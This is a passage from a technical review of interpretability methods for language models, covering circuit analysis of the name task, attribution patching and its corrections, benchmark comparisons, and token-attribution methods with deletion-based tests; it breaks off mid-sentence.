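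The S-inhibition heads signal which name is repeated and where it first occurred. Both signals matter, but the position matters more. These heads don't attend to the first "John", so they must get its position from heads that act at the second "John" and attend to earlier tokens. *Duplicate-token heads* do this by attending to the earlier occurrence of the same token. *Induction heads* do it indirectly, by attending to the token after the earlier occurrence ("went"), where *previous-token heads* have recorded that "John" came just before.

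Wang and colleagues checked this by patching the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads. Outputs from sentences with an altered position signal lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect. These heads therefore pass on the repeated name's position in the sentence, not the name itself.

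| Class of head | Works at | Attends mainly to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | the token after the first "John" | first "John" | records which token came before |
| Duplicate-token | second "John" | first "John" | signals the repetition and its position |
| Induction | second "John" | the token after the first "John" | sends the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | last token | second "John" | turns the name movers away from "John" |
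| Name mover | last token | "Mary" | raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | last token | "Mary" | lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | last token | varies | takes over if the name movers are missing |

The seven classes contain 26 heads. Each head counts only at the position where it works, so the circuit makes up about 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position. In this circuit, the second "John" can determine the answer while adding almost nothing to the final sum, because it affects the name movers' queries and so changes where they attend.

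To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside it. The mean logit difference, 3.56 in the full model, changed by 0.46, so the circuit alone achieves 87% of the model's performance. This test left the MLPs intact. The model still performs well when any single MLP other than the first is removed, but it can't do the task when all the later ones are removed together, so the circuit describes only the attention heads' part in the task.

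A circuit can score well on this test and still leave out heads that the model uses. Wang and colleagues therefore also removed the same set of heads from both the circuit and the full model. If the circuit is complete, the two should decline together. They did for random sets and for whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst case found sets whose removal left the two logit differences as much as 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original value. A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative name movers, came even closer to the full model on the first test (within 0.1), but it was easier to show that this circuit was incomplete. Agreement with the model's normal output is thus weak evidence that a list of heads is complete.

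The account did lead to a correct prediction. If the model finds the answer by avoiding the repeated name, repeating the other name should make it less accurate. Wang and colleagues inserted a short sentence about Mary before John hands over the drink. The mean logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. A similar sentence about John did not reduce performance (3.64 and 0.4%), so the added length was not the cause. They admit that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

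### Estimating every swap from one gradient

Exact patching needs a separate run for every unit it scores. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so scoring each head at each position of a 14-token sentence takes 144 × 14 = 2,016 runs. For a 1,024-token prompt in a model with 70 billion parameters, Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neurons, counting each neuron once per position.

Attribution patching, which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all these effects at once. It assumes that the metric responds to a head's output in a straight line:

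$$\hat{I}(h) = \bigl(h(x_{\text{corr}}) - h(x_{\text{clean}})\bigr)^{T}\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h}\bigg|_{x_{\text{clean}}}$$

The bracket is the change that the swap would make to the head's output, and the gradient is the rate at which the metric responds. One forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass on the clean prompt are enough to compute both for every head. The formula is closely related to the pruning score of Michel and colleagues. If the stored output were a vector of zeros, the estimate would equal minus the slope they calculate for the head's mask.

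*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) extended the estimate from components to edges, the connections that carry one component's output into another's input, such as from an S-inhibition head to a name mover. An earlier algorithm, ACDC, found circuits by testing edges one at a time with exact patching and cutting those that made little difference. The paper's method, edge attribution patching, scores all edges from the same gradients.

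### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

The straight-line assumption fails in two typical ways, according to Kramár and colleagues, and both make an important unit look unimportant.

The first error occurs when attention is already close to its maximum. If only one key changes, the attention weight on that position is an S-shaped function of its score, flat at both ends. Suppose the key for "Mary" gives a score of 6 and a weight of 0.998, and the corrupted key would lower the score to −2 and the weight to 0.119, a change of −0.88. The slope at 6 is only 0.0025, so a linear estimate of the change is 8 × −0.0025 = −0.02, which is about 45 times too small.

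The other failure occurs when a unit's direct effect and its effect through later layers nearly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is +1.00 and the effect through later layers is −0.90, so the true total is +0.10. If the gradient overstates the second effect by 10%, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.99 = +0.01, a tenth of the true value.

Their improved method, AtP\*, addresses each problem. For queries and keys, it puts the corrupted value into the softmax, recomputes the attention weights exactly, and uses the gradient only for the steps after that. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes. For cancellation, it repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. In the example, blocking the layer responsible for the −0.99 gives an estimate of +1.00, so the average is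 no longer close to zero.

Kramár and colleagues tested these methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted the forward passes needed to find the units with the largest true effects, including those used to confirm each candidate by exact patching. Plain attribution patching beat every alternative they tried, such as swapping random groups of units, and AtP\* improved on it. On a prompt about cities and countries, most of the improvement for attention units came from recomputing the softmax. Cancellation tends to vary from prompt to prompt, so they recommend the full method for single pairs of prompts and only the softmax correction when averaging the effects of attention units over a dataset. To check for missed units, they swap random groups of the low-scoring ones and calculate an upper limit on the effect of any one of them.

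These tests evaluate the order of the scores, not their size. They also treat a head's query, key, value and output as separate units. The softmax correction applies to the query and key, so it can't improve the estimate for a head's output. That estimate may still be wrong when the output affects a later head's softmax.

### How far off the estimates are

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured attribution patching's error against exact patching in models with up to 9 billion parameters. They trace most of the error to how the downstream network responds, rather than to the component itself. For MLP neurons, the curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. They therefore argue that AtP\* is incomplete because it addresses only the nearest nonlinearity. However,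 they did not test AtP\*, and its layer-blocking step does act downstream.

Their own correction adds the next term of the Taylor series:

$$\hat{I}_2 = g^{T}\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{T} H\, \delta$$

Here δ is the change in the head's output, *g* is the gradient, and *H* contains the second derivatives of the metric. An extra backward pass per head gives the new term without computing all of *H*. For large swaps, the method divides δ into several steps and corrects each one. The table gives the average error, as a percentage of the range of true effects, for the five components with the largest true effects.

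| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected in one step | Corrected in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The correction works well for the name task in two of the three models, but in Pythia-410M a single step overshoots badly. On the factual prompts, where the corrupted prompt had a random token in place of a word, the correction hardly helps, and the scores remain off by about half the range.

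Attribution patching can still identify candidates well. On the name task in GPT-2 small, its top 20 heads included 95% of the true top 20. But it can badly misrank individual heads. Head 4.11, an early member of the circuit, ranked 7th by exact patching and 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. One correction step raised it to 12th.

A few exact measurements can also improve the estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the error in a head's estimate tends to recur across prompts of the same task. They patched selected heads exactly on some prompts, calculated each head's average error, and added it to the estimates for new prompts. On factual prompts, this correction cut the error in the heads' average effects by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models. On the name task in one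 of them, Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error by 52%. They think that choosing which heads to measure by the size of their estimated effects biased the correction.

### Rankings on a shared benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests whether high-scoring components can do a task together. Its tasks are the name task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. For each method, the benchmark keeps the highest-scoring edges, gives all others the values they have on a corrupted prompt, and measures how much of the logit difference *m* remains:

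$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing kept})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing kept})}$$

It repeats this for circuits that keep from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the resulting curve, and higher is better. It can exceed 1, because a circuit that leaves out harmful parts, such as the negative name movers, may favor the right answer more strongly than the full model does. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is the best score. A method does well on CMD if its circuits behave like the full model, including the effects of its harmful parts.

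In the original comparison, the best method on average was edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several inputs between the corrupted and the clean one. Scores for whole components did much worse than scores for edges. This is partly because the comparison's rules count keeping a component as keeping all its outgoing edges, and a head may be useful for only one of them.

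Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, later reached higher scores with a method called GIM. It changes the backward pass by flattening the attention weights, treating the normalisation scale as fixed, and halving gradients where two quantities that depend on the same input are multiplied. This is meant to estimate what happens when several interacting parts change together. The table gives the CPR that Edin and colleagues report, with averages over 11 model-task combinations.

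| Method | Average | GPT-2 small, names | Qwen-2.5-0.5B, names | Qwen-2.5-0.5B, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Exact edge patching | – | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.93 | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| Same, with integrated gradients over inputs | 1.56 | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| Hybrid ensemble | – | 2.23 | 1.88 | 1.22 |
| GIM | 2.13 | 2.24 | 2.02 | 2.47 |

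The hybrid ensemble, from a 2025 competition on the benchmark, averages three kinds of edge attribution patching with a method that learns which edges to cut. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that it scored 2.43 on hidden test questions for the name task in GPT-2 small, slightly higher than exact patching, which scored 2.30. Another entry discarded edges whose scores changed sign between resamples of the data, and had some of the best CMD scores.

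Exact patching does worse on Qwen than several of the methods meant to approximate it. On a small model that Mueller and colleagues had trained to contain a known circuit, it separated the true edges from the others worse than random scores did. They used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow, which may be part of the reason. Exact patching also changes one edge at a time, while the benchmark changes most of the network at once, and the pruning experiments showed that separate effects need not add up.

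GIM's ranking also depends on the test. It has the highest average on the benchmark, but when Zhang and Wang used exact patching of single components as the standard, it did significantly worse than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 comparisons. These results don't conflict, because the benchmark removes many components and exact patching removes one. Mueller and colleagues did not include AtP\* among the benchmark's baselines, and Zhang and Wang left it out because it scores units of a different size. The evidence for AtP\* comes from the experiments of Kramár and colleagues.

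### The replacement and the direction

Someone who simply wants to know what a model loses without a head has no natural second prompt to take values from. For this case, Li and Janson propose their least damaging constant, a method they call *optimal ablation*:

$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathcal{L}\bigl(x \mid do(h \leftarrow a)\bigr)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss. Li and Janson prove that no other replacement that ignores the current input can give a lower average loss. Zero and mean ablation also insert constants, so their loss can't be lower than that of the best constant. Resample ablation inserts random draws, and its average loss can't be lower either, because no single draw gives a loss below the minimum. Any damage beyond that of optimal ablation must therefore be spoofing, since the best constant also contains no information about the input.

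On MIB, however, values from the corrupted prompt worked better than optimal ablation. For edge attribution patching on the name task in GPT-2 small, the CMD was 0.30 with optimal ablation, 0.29 with mean ablation and 0.03 with values from the corrupted prompt. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the benchmark also uses corrupted prompts to test the circuits. A swap between matched prompts also keeps whatever the two have in common, such as sentence structure, whereas a constant removes everything specific to the input.

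In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that, in one case, ablating and patching the same head had their largest effects at different layers. They studied TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that predicts a missing value in a table from the other rows. Their version has 18 layers, each with three heads that carry information between columns. On a task where the missing value was *a* × *b* + *c*, ablating Head 2 had its largest effect at layer 0, where it changed the output by 0.076 standard deviations, about five times as much as ablating any other head at any layer. Patching Head 2's clean output into a corrupted run had its largest effect at layer 6 (0.228 standard deviations). Patching also didn't single out Head 2, since patching Head 0 at layer 13 had an equally large effect.

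Gupta and colleagues conclude that the layer where the model depends most on the head differs from the layer where restoring it helps most. This could happen if Head 2 at layer 0 computes something that later steps depend on but that hardly differs between the clean and corrupted tables. Removing the head would then disrupt those steps, while restoring it would change little. But the two experiments differ both in direction and in what they put in the head's place, so we can't tell which difference moved the peak to another layer. Each layer of a standard transformer also has its own set of heads, so "Head 2" at layer 0 and "Head 2" at layer 6 are different units that share a number.

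The pattern also changed with the task. When the value to predict was the square of the sum of 50 columns, the ablation effect of Head 2 was largest at layer 16 (0.074) and nearly as large at layer 0 (0.066). Patching this head had its largest effect at layer 13, where inserting the clean output pushed the prediction further from its clean value, by 18.5% of the gap. Gupta and colleagues suggest that by this depth the two runs had diverged too far for a clean activation to fit the surrounding computation.

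## Scoring input tokens and testing the scores

Token scores are easier to check than head scores, because researchers only need to edit the prompt and compare the output probabilities. Computing the scores is still hard, because a prompt can contain thousands of tokens and a token's effect often depends on which others are present.

The scored unit can be larger than a token. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls each scored part of the prompt, usually a sentence, a *source*. It distinguishes a source that supports a statement from one that led the model to write it. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, no source supports the statement, but the misread sentence still led to it. Token attribution is about what led to the output, whether or not it supports the output.

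### Deleting parts of the prompt

Leave-one-out is the simplest method. It deletes one source and measures how far the log-probability of the original response falls. For a response *R*, a context *C* and a source $s_i$, the score is

$$\tau_i = \log p(R \mid C) - \log p(R \mid C \text{ without } s_i)$$

This takes one run per source. Each score measures the effect of deleting one source with everything else in place, so the effect of deleting several at once may not equal the sum of their scores. The effects of removing heads did not add up either.

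The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, deals with this by averaging a source's effect over all the sets of other sources that might be present:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

Here *N* is the set of all *n* sources and *f*(*S*) is the model's output when only the sources in *S* are present. The scores add up to the difference between the output with every source and the output with none. But the number of sets doubles with each added source. A 14-token sentence already has 16,384 sets, so researchers have to work from a sample of them.

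ContextCite also samples, but fits a surrogate model, a simple formula that predicts what the language model does when parts of the context are missing:

1. Pick a random set of sentences to keep, each with probability one half. Record it as a vector *v* with a 1 for each sentence kept and a 0 for each one deleted.
2. Compute the probability *p* that the model would give its original response to what is left. Convert it to log-odds, $g(v) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, because a straight line fits a quantity without upper and lower limits better than it fits a probability.
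3. Repeat this *n* times and find the weights *w* and constant *b* that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\bigl(g(v_k) - b - w^{T} v_k\bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

Each weight is the score of one sentence. The last term, the LASSO penalty, pushes most weights to exactly zero. This suits the problem because Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that only a few sentences usually matter to any one statement. The penalty also saves computation because fewer deletions are needed. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, they scored 98 sentences from 32 random deletions, too few to determine 98 weights without the penalty. Two of the sentences accounted for most of the response, and the effect of deleting both was roughly the sum of their separate effects, so the linear formula fitted well.

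### Gradients and relevance propagation

A single backward pass gives a gradient for every token. Let *F* be the output to explain, such as the logit of the answer, and $x_t$ the embedding of token *t*. The length of the gradient measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the embedding. Gradient times input, another common score, multiplies the gradient by the embedding itself:

$$s_t = x_t^{T}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_t}$$

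This score has the same form as the pruning score of Michel and colleagues, with a token's embedding in place of a head's output. It estimates how far *F* would fall if the embedding shrank to zero. The estimate can be badly wrong when *F* has levelled off. Suppose *F* rises one-for-one with a single input until the input reaches 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2, the gradient and the score are both zero, although setting the input to zero would lower *F* by 1.

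Integrated gradients, which Hao and colleagues adapted to attention weights, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the real input:

$$\text{IG}_t = (x_t - x'_t)^{T} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_t}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5. The score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is right. The scores of all tokens sum to $F(x) - F(x')$.

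But text has no obvious baseline. An embedding of all zeros doesn't correspond to a word, and neither do the points between it and a real embedding. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every such method depends on a choice of this kind, and that researchers should report it along with the scores. They cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

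Relevance propagation passes the output's score back through the network layer by layer. Each unit divides its share of the score, called its relevance, among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit with relevance 6 received 2 from one input and 1 from another, those inputs get relevance 4 and 2. The total stays the same, apart from small losses to constant terms in the network. Sarpong and Commey note that in simple networks made of ReLU units without constant terms, a standard version of the method gives the same result as gradient times input.

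Attention needs extra rules because it multiplies attention weights by value vectors, and both depend on the input. AttnLRP, a 2024 version for transformers, gives half the relevance to each, then uses a linear approximation of the softmax to carry the weights' half back to the queries and keys. A token can therefore receive credit both for the content that a head copies from it and for redirecting attention, as the second "John" does in the name task.

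### Attention weights as scores

Scores based on attention weights take the least extra computation, since the model already produces the weights. The simplest approach is to average the weight on each token over all heads and layers. This average can be misleading because each weight multiplies a vector that may be short or irrelevant to the answer, and because the vectors in later layers mix information from several tokens.

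Attention rollout deals with the mixing. It averages the heads of each layer into one matrix $\bar{A}_\ell$, adds the identity matrix *I* to represent what the residual stream carries forward unchanged, and multiplies the layers together:

$$\text{Rollout} = \hat{A}_L\,\hat{A}_{L-1} \cdots \hat{A}_1, \qquad \hat{A}_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\bar{A}_\ell + I\bigr)$$

The product adds up every path by which attention could carry information from a token to the last position. It leaves out the vectors carried along those paths and treats all heads as equally relevant. As a remedy, *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the answer's logit with respect to that weight and discards the negative gradients. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang,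 Chuang and Madry, 2025) instead learns how much to rely on each head.

### The dispute of 2019

Many researchers presented attention weights as explanations before anyone tested the practice systematically. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested it on models with a single attention layer on top of a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions. The tasks included sentiment, news topics, medical records and question answering.

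Jain and Wallace first checked whether attention weights ranked words in the same order as gradients and leave-one-out did. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Attention's average agreement with gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across the datasets, and with leave-one-out from 0.05 to 0.44. Gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed more with each other than with attention. When Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with a layer that processes each word separately, attention's agreement with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. This suggests that the BiLSTM causes the low agreement, because it mixes information from the whole text into every position before attention is applied.

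Then they kept the trained model and changed only its attention weights. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference to the output. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering), and they often found very different ones. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones highlighted "was", but the model's output was 0.01 both times. Detecting diabetes in medical records was an exception. A few words are decisive in that task, and changing the weights did change the output for patients the model judged diabetic.

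A few months later, Serrano and Smith (2019) applied a less demanding standard in *Is Attention Interpretable?*. They asked only whether the weights correctly rank the inputs to the attention layer, regardless of any mixing before that layer. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and ran the rest of the model. The models sorted reviews and questions into five or ten classes.

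Removing the item with the highest attention weight usually changed the output more than removing a random item. But in 84% to 90% of test cases, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed their main model's predicted class. They then removed items in ranked order until the class changed, which should take few removals if the ranking is good. In every model that mixed information between words before attention, ranking by gradient needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as ranking by attention weight did. In models without such mixing, attention weights did about as well as gradients or better.

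In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative attention weights separately for each text and let each weight vary freely. A real model computes its weights from parameters that it uses for all texts, and some settings of those weights may not be produced by any choice of parameters. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete models to make the same predictions as the original with different attention weights.

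They also proposed simpler checks. One replaced the learned attention weights with uniform ones, which hardly reduced accuracy on two of the news datasets. The learned weights therefore contributed little on those datasets, so there was little to explain. Another check gave fixed attention weights to a simpler model that processes words separately. The original weights helped this model more than weights from the adversarially trained models did, which suggests that the original weights contain information about which words matter.

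The reply weakens the argument from alternative weights. Someone can set different weights by hand and get the same output, so the output doesn't determine the weights, but the original weights may still have helped produce it. A prediction can also have more than one sufficient explanation, as Jain and Wallace acknowledge.

Their finding of weak agreement with other scores holds up better. According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), Wiegreffe and Pinter partly accepted that finding and the experiment behind it. The weak agreement is hard to interpret, though, because neither gradients nor leave-one-out is a ground truth. Serrano and Smith's removal tests are stronger evidence because they measure effects directly. The objection about artificial weights also applies less to these tests, because they keep the model's own ranking and measure how well it predicts the effects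 of removal.

All three papers study classifiers with one or two attention layers, and their results may not carry over to transformers with hundreds of heads. Theory has not settled the question either. Naim and Asher (2024) argue in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* that formal arguments against using attention weights as explanations are incorrect, and they propose a way to isolate the part of an attention matrix that affects the output. For language models, the more useful evidence comes from comparing tokens' attention scores with the effect of deleting those tokens.

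### Tests by deletion

The top-*k* drop deletes the *k* highest-scoring sources together and measures the fall in the log-probability of the original response:

$$\text{Top-}k\text{ drop} = \log p(R \mid C) - \log p(R \mid C \text{ without the top } k)$$

A larger drop means the method found sources that matter more. For *k* = 1, no method can produce a larger drop than leave-one-out, which measures the drop from deleting each source individually.

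The top-*k* drop ignores all the scores below the cut. The linear datamodelling score (LDS) tests them all. It deletes random sets of sources, predicts each result by adding up the scores of the sources that remain, and compares the order of the predictions with the order of the measured probabilities:

$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Bigl(\{p(R \mid v_1), \ldots, p(R \mid v_m)\},\; \{\tau^{T} v_1, \ldots, \tau^{T} v_m\}\Bigr)$$

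where τ is the list of scores, each *v* marks the sources kept, and ρ is Spearman's rank correlation.

Suppose a method gives sentences A, B and C scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.3. With all three present, the model gives its original response with probability 0.80. Five random deletions have these invented results:

| Sentences kept | Sum of scores | Measured probability | Predicted rank | Measured rank |
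|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 3.0 | 0.70 | 1 | 2 |
| A, C | 2.3 | 0.75 | 2 | 1 |
| B, C | 1.3 | 0.20 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.05 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.10 | 5 | 4 |

The ranks differ by 1 in four rows, so the squared differences sum to 4 and

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{5 \times (5^2 - 1)} = 0.8$$

Both errors occur because the method scores B above C, although C contributes more to the response. If B and C exchanged scores, the LDS would be 1. The top-1 drop can't detect this mistake, because A ranks first either way and deleting it gives a drop of log(0.80/0.20) = 1.39. The top-2 drop can detect it, because deleting A and B gives 2.08, while deleting A and C gives 2.77.

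An LDS of 1 means only that the scores predict the order of the effects correctly. Multiplying every score by ten wouldn't change the LDS, so a high LDS doesn't show that the scores predict the size of an effect.

A deletion curve tests the whole ranking. The experimenter deletes sources one after another and plots the probability of the original response against the share deleted. When the most relevant sources are deleted first, a good ranking makes the curve fall quickly, so a small area under it is better. When the least relevant are deleted first, a good ranking keeps the curve high, so a large area is better. In the example, the probabilities under the mistaken ranking are 0.80, 0.20, 0.10 as A and then B are deleted, compared with 0.80, 0.20, 0.05 under the correct ranking. In the opposite order, C is deleted first under the mistaken ranking, which leaves 0.70, while B is deleted first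 under the correct one, which leaves 0.75.

Most-relevant-first deletion tests whether the top-ranked sources are necessary for the response, and least-relevant-first deletion tests whether they are sufficient. As with heads, passing one test doesn't imply passing the other.

### Unnatural inputs

All these tests can produce unnatural prompts, so the output may change because the input is strange rather than because the deleted words carried information. A method could then score well by finding the words whose removal most disrupts the model. The same problem occurs in head ablation, where it is called spoofing.

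One reply is to make the deletion less disruptive. Serrano and Smith rescaled the remaining attention weights because the vector that summarises the document would otherwise shrink towards zero in a way that never happened in training. Deleting whole sentences, as ContextCite usually does, also tends to leave grammatical text, although a later sentence may refer to something that was deleted.

Other methods fill the gap with plausible text. ReAGent, one of the methods used by Walker and Ewetz (2025) in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, replaces words with the predictions of a second language model. This changes what the score measures. In "the Eiffel Tower in Paris", a language model asked to fill in "Eiffel" would probably put the same word back, so the replacement would have no effect even if the original model relied heavily on the word. In Sarpong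 and Commey's more general description, an absent feature can take either a reference value, regardless of the rest of the input, or a value that is likely given the rest. The two approaches agree only if the features are independent, which words in a sentence are not.

The objection is also much weaker when the user plans to delete text. Someone who wants to shorten a prompt needs to know what the model will do with the shortened version, even if that version is strange. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept only the sentences with the highest scores under their method and asked Llama-3-8B again, it gave better answers on two question-answering datasets. The objection still applies to claims about how the model used the complete prompt, and the best check on those is to repeat the test with a different kind of replacement.

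### Surrogates, gradients and curvature compared

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with leave-one-out, averaged attention, gradient length and similarity of meaning on Llama-3-8B and the smaller Phi-3-mini. The tasks were answering questions about a Wikipedia article, answering questions that draw on several documents, and summarising the news. With only 32 deletions per response, ContextCite matched or beat all four methods on both the LDS and the top-*k* drop for *k* = 1, 3 and 5. The LDS favours ContextCite because it uses the same kind of random deletions that ContextCite fits its scores to, but the top-*k* drop doesn't favour it in this way. In a separate test with malicious instructions hidden in the context, ContextCite ranked the malicious instruction first more than 95% of the time.

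Averaged attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. So attention weights can be good token scores for some models, but there is no way to know in advance which ones.

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, try to get more from a single gradient by changing what it explains. Let *y* be the vector at the last position just before the unembedding, and $J_t$ the matrix of derivatives of *y* with respect to the embedding of token *t*. They choose a direction *v* and score each token by how strongly it can move *y* in that direction:

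$$\text{Influence}_t = \lVert v^{T} J_t \rVert_2, \qquad J_t = \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_t}$$

Semantic Scope takes *v* to be the unembedding vector of one word, so the score is the length of the gradient of that word's logit. Temperature Scope takes the direction of *y* itself. The length of *y* controls how sharply the predicted probabilities peak, so this finds the tokens that affect the model's confidence. Fisher Scope takes the direction in which a small change to *y* alters the whole distribution most. That is the leading eigenvector of

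$$W^{T}\bigl(\text{diag}(p) - pp^{T}\bigr)W$$

where *W* is the unembedding matrix and *p* the predicted probabilities. Each score needs one backward pass.

To test them, Liu and colleagues replaced the top 5%, 10% and 20% of token embeddings with zeros, measured how much the log-probability of the correct next word fell, and combined the falls into one number, an area over the deletion curve. They used 1,000 passages from LAMBADA, where the task is to predict the last word of a story passage, and 1,000 from a set of German-to-English translations. The table shows this number, where larger is better, for the better of two established methods (gradient times input and integrated gradients) and for the best of the three Scopes.

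| Model | LAMBADA, established | LAMBADA, Scope | Translation, established | Translation, Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | 1.28 | 1.32 | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 1.12 | 1.17 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.72 | 1.86 | 1.36 | 1.38 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.39 | 1.55 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 1.56 | 1.67 | 1.36 | 1.39 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 1.70 | 1.81 | 1.34 | 1.20 |

A Scope was significantly better in 10 of the 12 settings. The difference for Qwen2.5 1.5B on translation was inconclusive, and integrated gradients did better on translation with Gemma-3 4B. The ten improvements were small, from 2% to 12%, and comparing the best of three Scopes with the best of two other methods slightly favors the Scopes. Fisher and Temperature Scope did well even though neither uses the correct word, whose probability the test measures. Semantic Scope does use it, but beat gradient times input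 in only half the settings. The comparison includes no deletion or surrogate method, so it doesn't show how the Scopes compare with ContextCite.

Liu and colleagues also repeated the test with a padding token in place of zeros. A Scope then had the best or joint best average in all 12 settings. But for translation with Gemma-3 4B, Temperature Scope went from the worst method other than random scoring to the best, and with Gemma-3 1B, every method except random scoring got almost the same result. The choice of replacement doesn't seem to affect the general advantage of the Scopes, but it can change how the methods rank for a particular model.

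A different response to the limits of gradients is to add second derivatives, which can detect an effect where the gradient is zero. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, combine three quantities for each token *i*:

$$\text{Attr}_i = M_i\,\bigl(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i\bigr)$$

$M_i$ is the token's share of an attention rollout that also accounts for the size of the value vectors. $S_i$ measures the curvature of the answer's log-probability with respect to the token's embedding, estimated from random vectors because the full matrix of second derivatives would be too large. $I_i$ is the change in the predicted distribution when the token is masked. Both β and γ are set to 0.5. Because $M_i$ multiplies the rest of the score, a token that receives almost no attention gets a low score even if masking it changes the output.

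The HETA paper compares its method with nine others on three datasets. One test, Soft-NC, perturbs the input according to each method's token scores and measures how far the output distribution shifts. On questions about characters' motives, HETA scored 9.2 with GPT-J 6B and 8.6 with Llama-3.1-70B, while the best of the other methods scored 1.89 and 1.28. Across the three models in the main comparison, HETA's Soft-NC score was about two to seven times that of the best other method. HETA's masking step already measures how the output responds when a token is hidden, which probably helps on this kind of test. HETA also takes more time and memory than the gradient methods.

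A second test measured whether the scores pick out the right evidence. Pramanik and colleagues built 2,000 paragraphs that join a piece of a story to a science passage containing the answer to a question. GPT-4o and GPT-5 marked the relevant words, although the paper sometimes calls these labels human annotations. The test score is the share of attribution on the marked words in the science passage minus the share on the story. HETA came first here too, with test scores from 4.25 to 5.10 on four models. But HETA's token scores are never negative, and if they sum to 1 over the paragraph, as the definition requires, the test score can't exceed 1. The published figures must be on some other scale, so it is safer to rely on the order of the methods than on the size of the gap.

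### Carrying scores through generated reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning, the final answer may depend on the prompt mostly through the intermediate steps. In that case, methods that score only the prompt's direct influence on the answer miss much of its influence. Walker and Ewetz address this with CAGE, which can build on any method that scores the tokens or sentences before a given one.

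CAGE applies the chosen method to each generated sentence in turn, and scores both the prompt sentences and the sentences that the model has already written. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the influences on each generated sentence sum to 1. These numbers form a matrix *A*, and the total influence over all paths is

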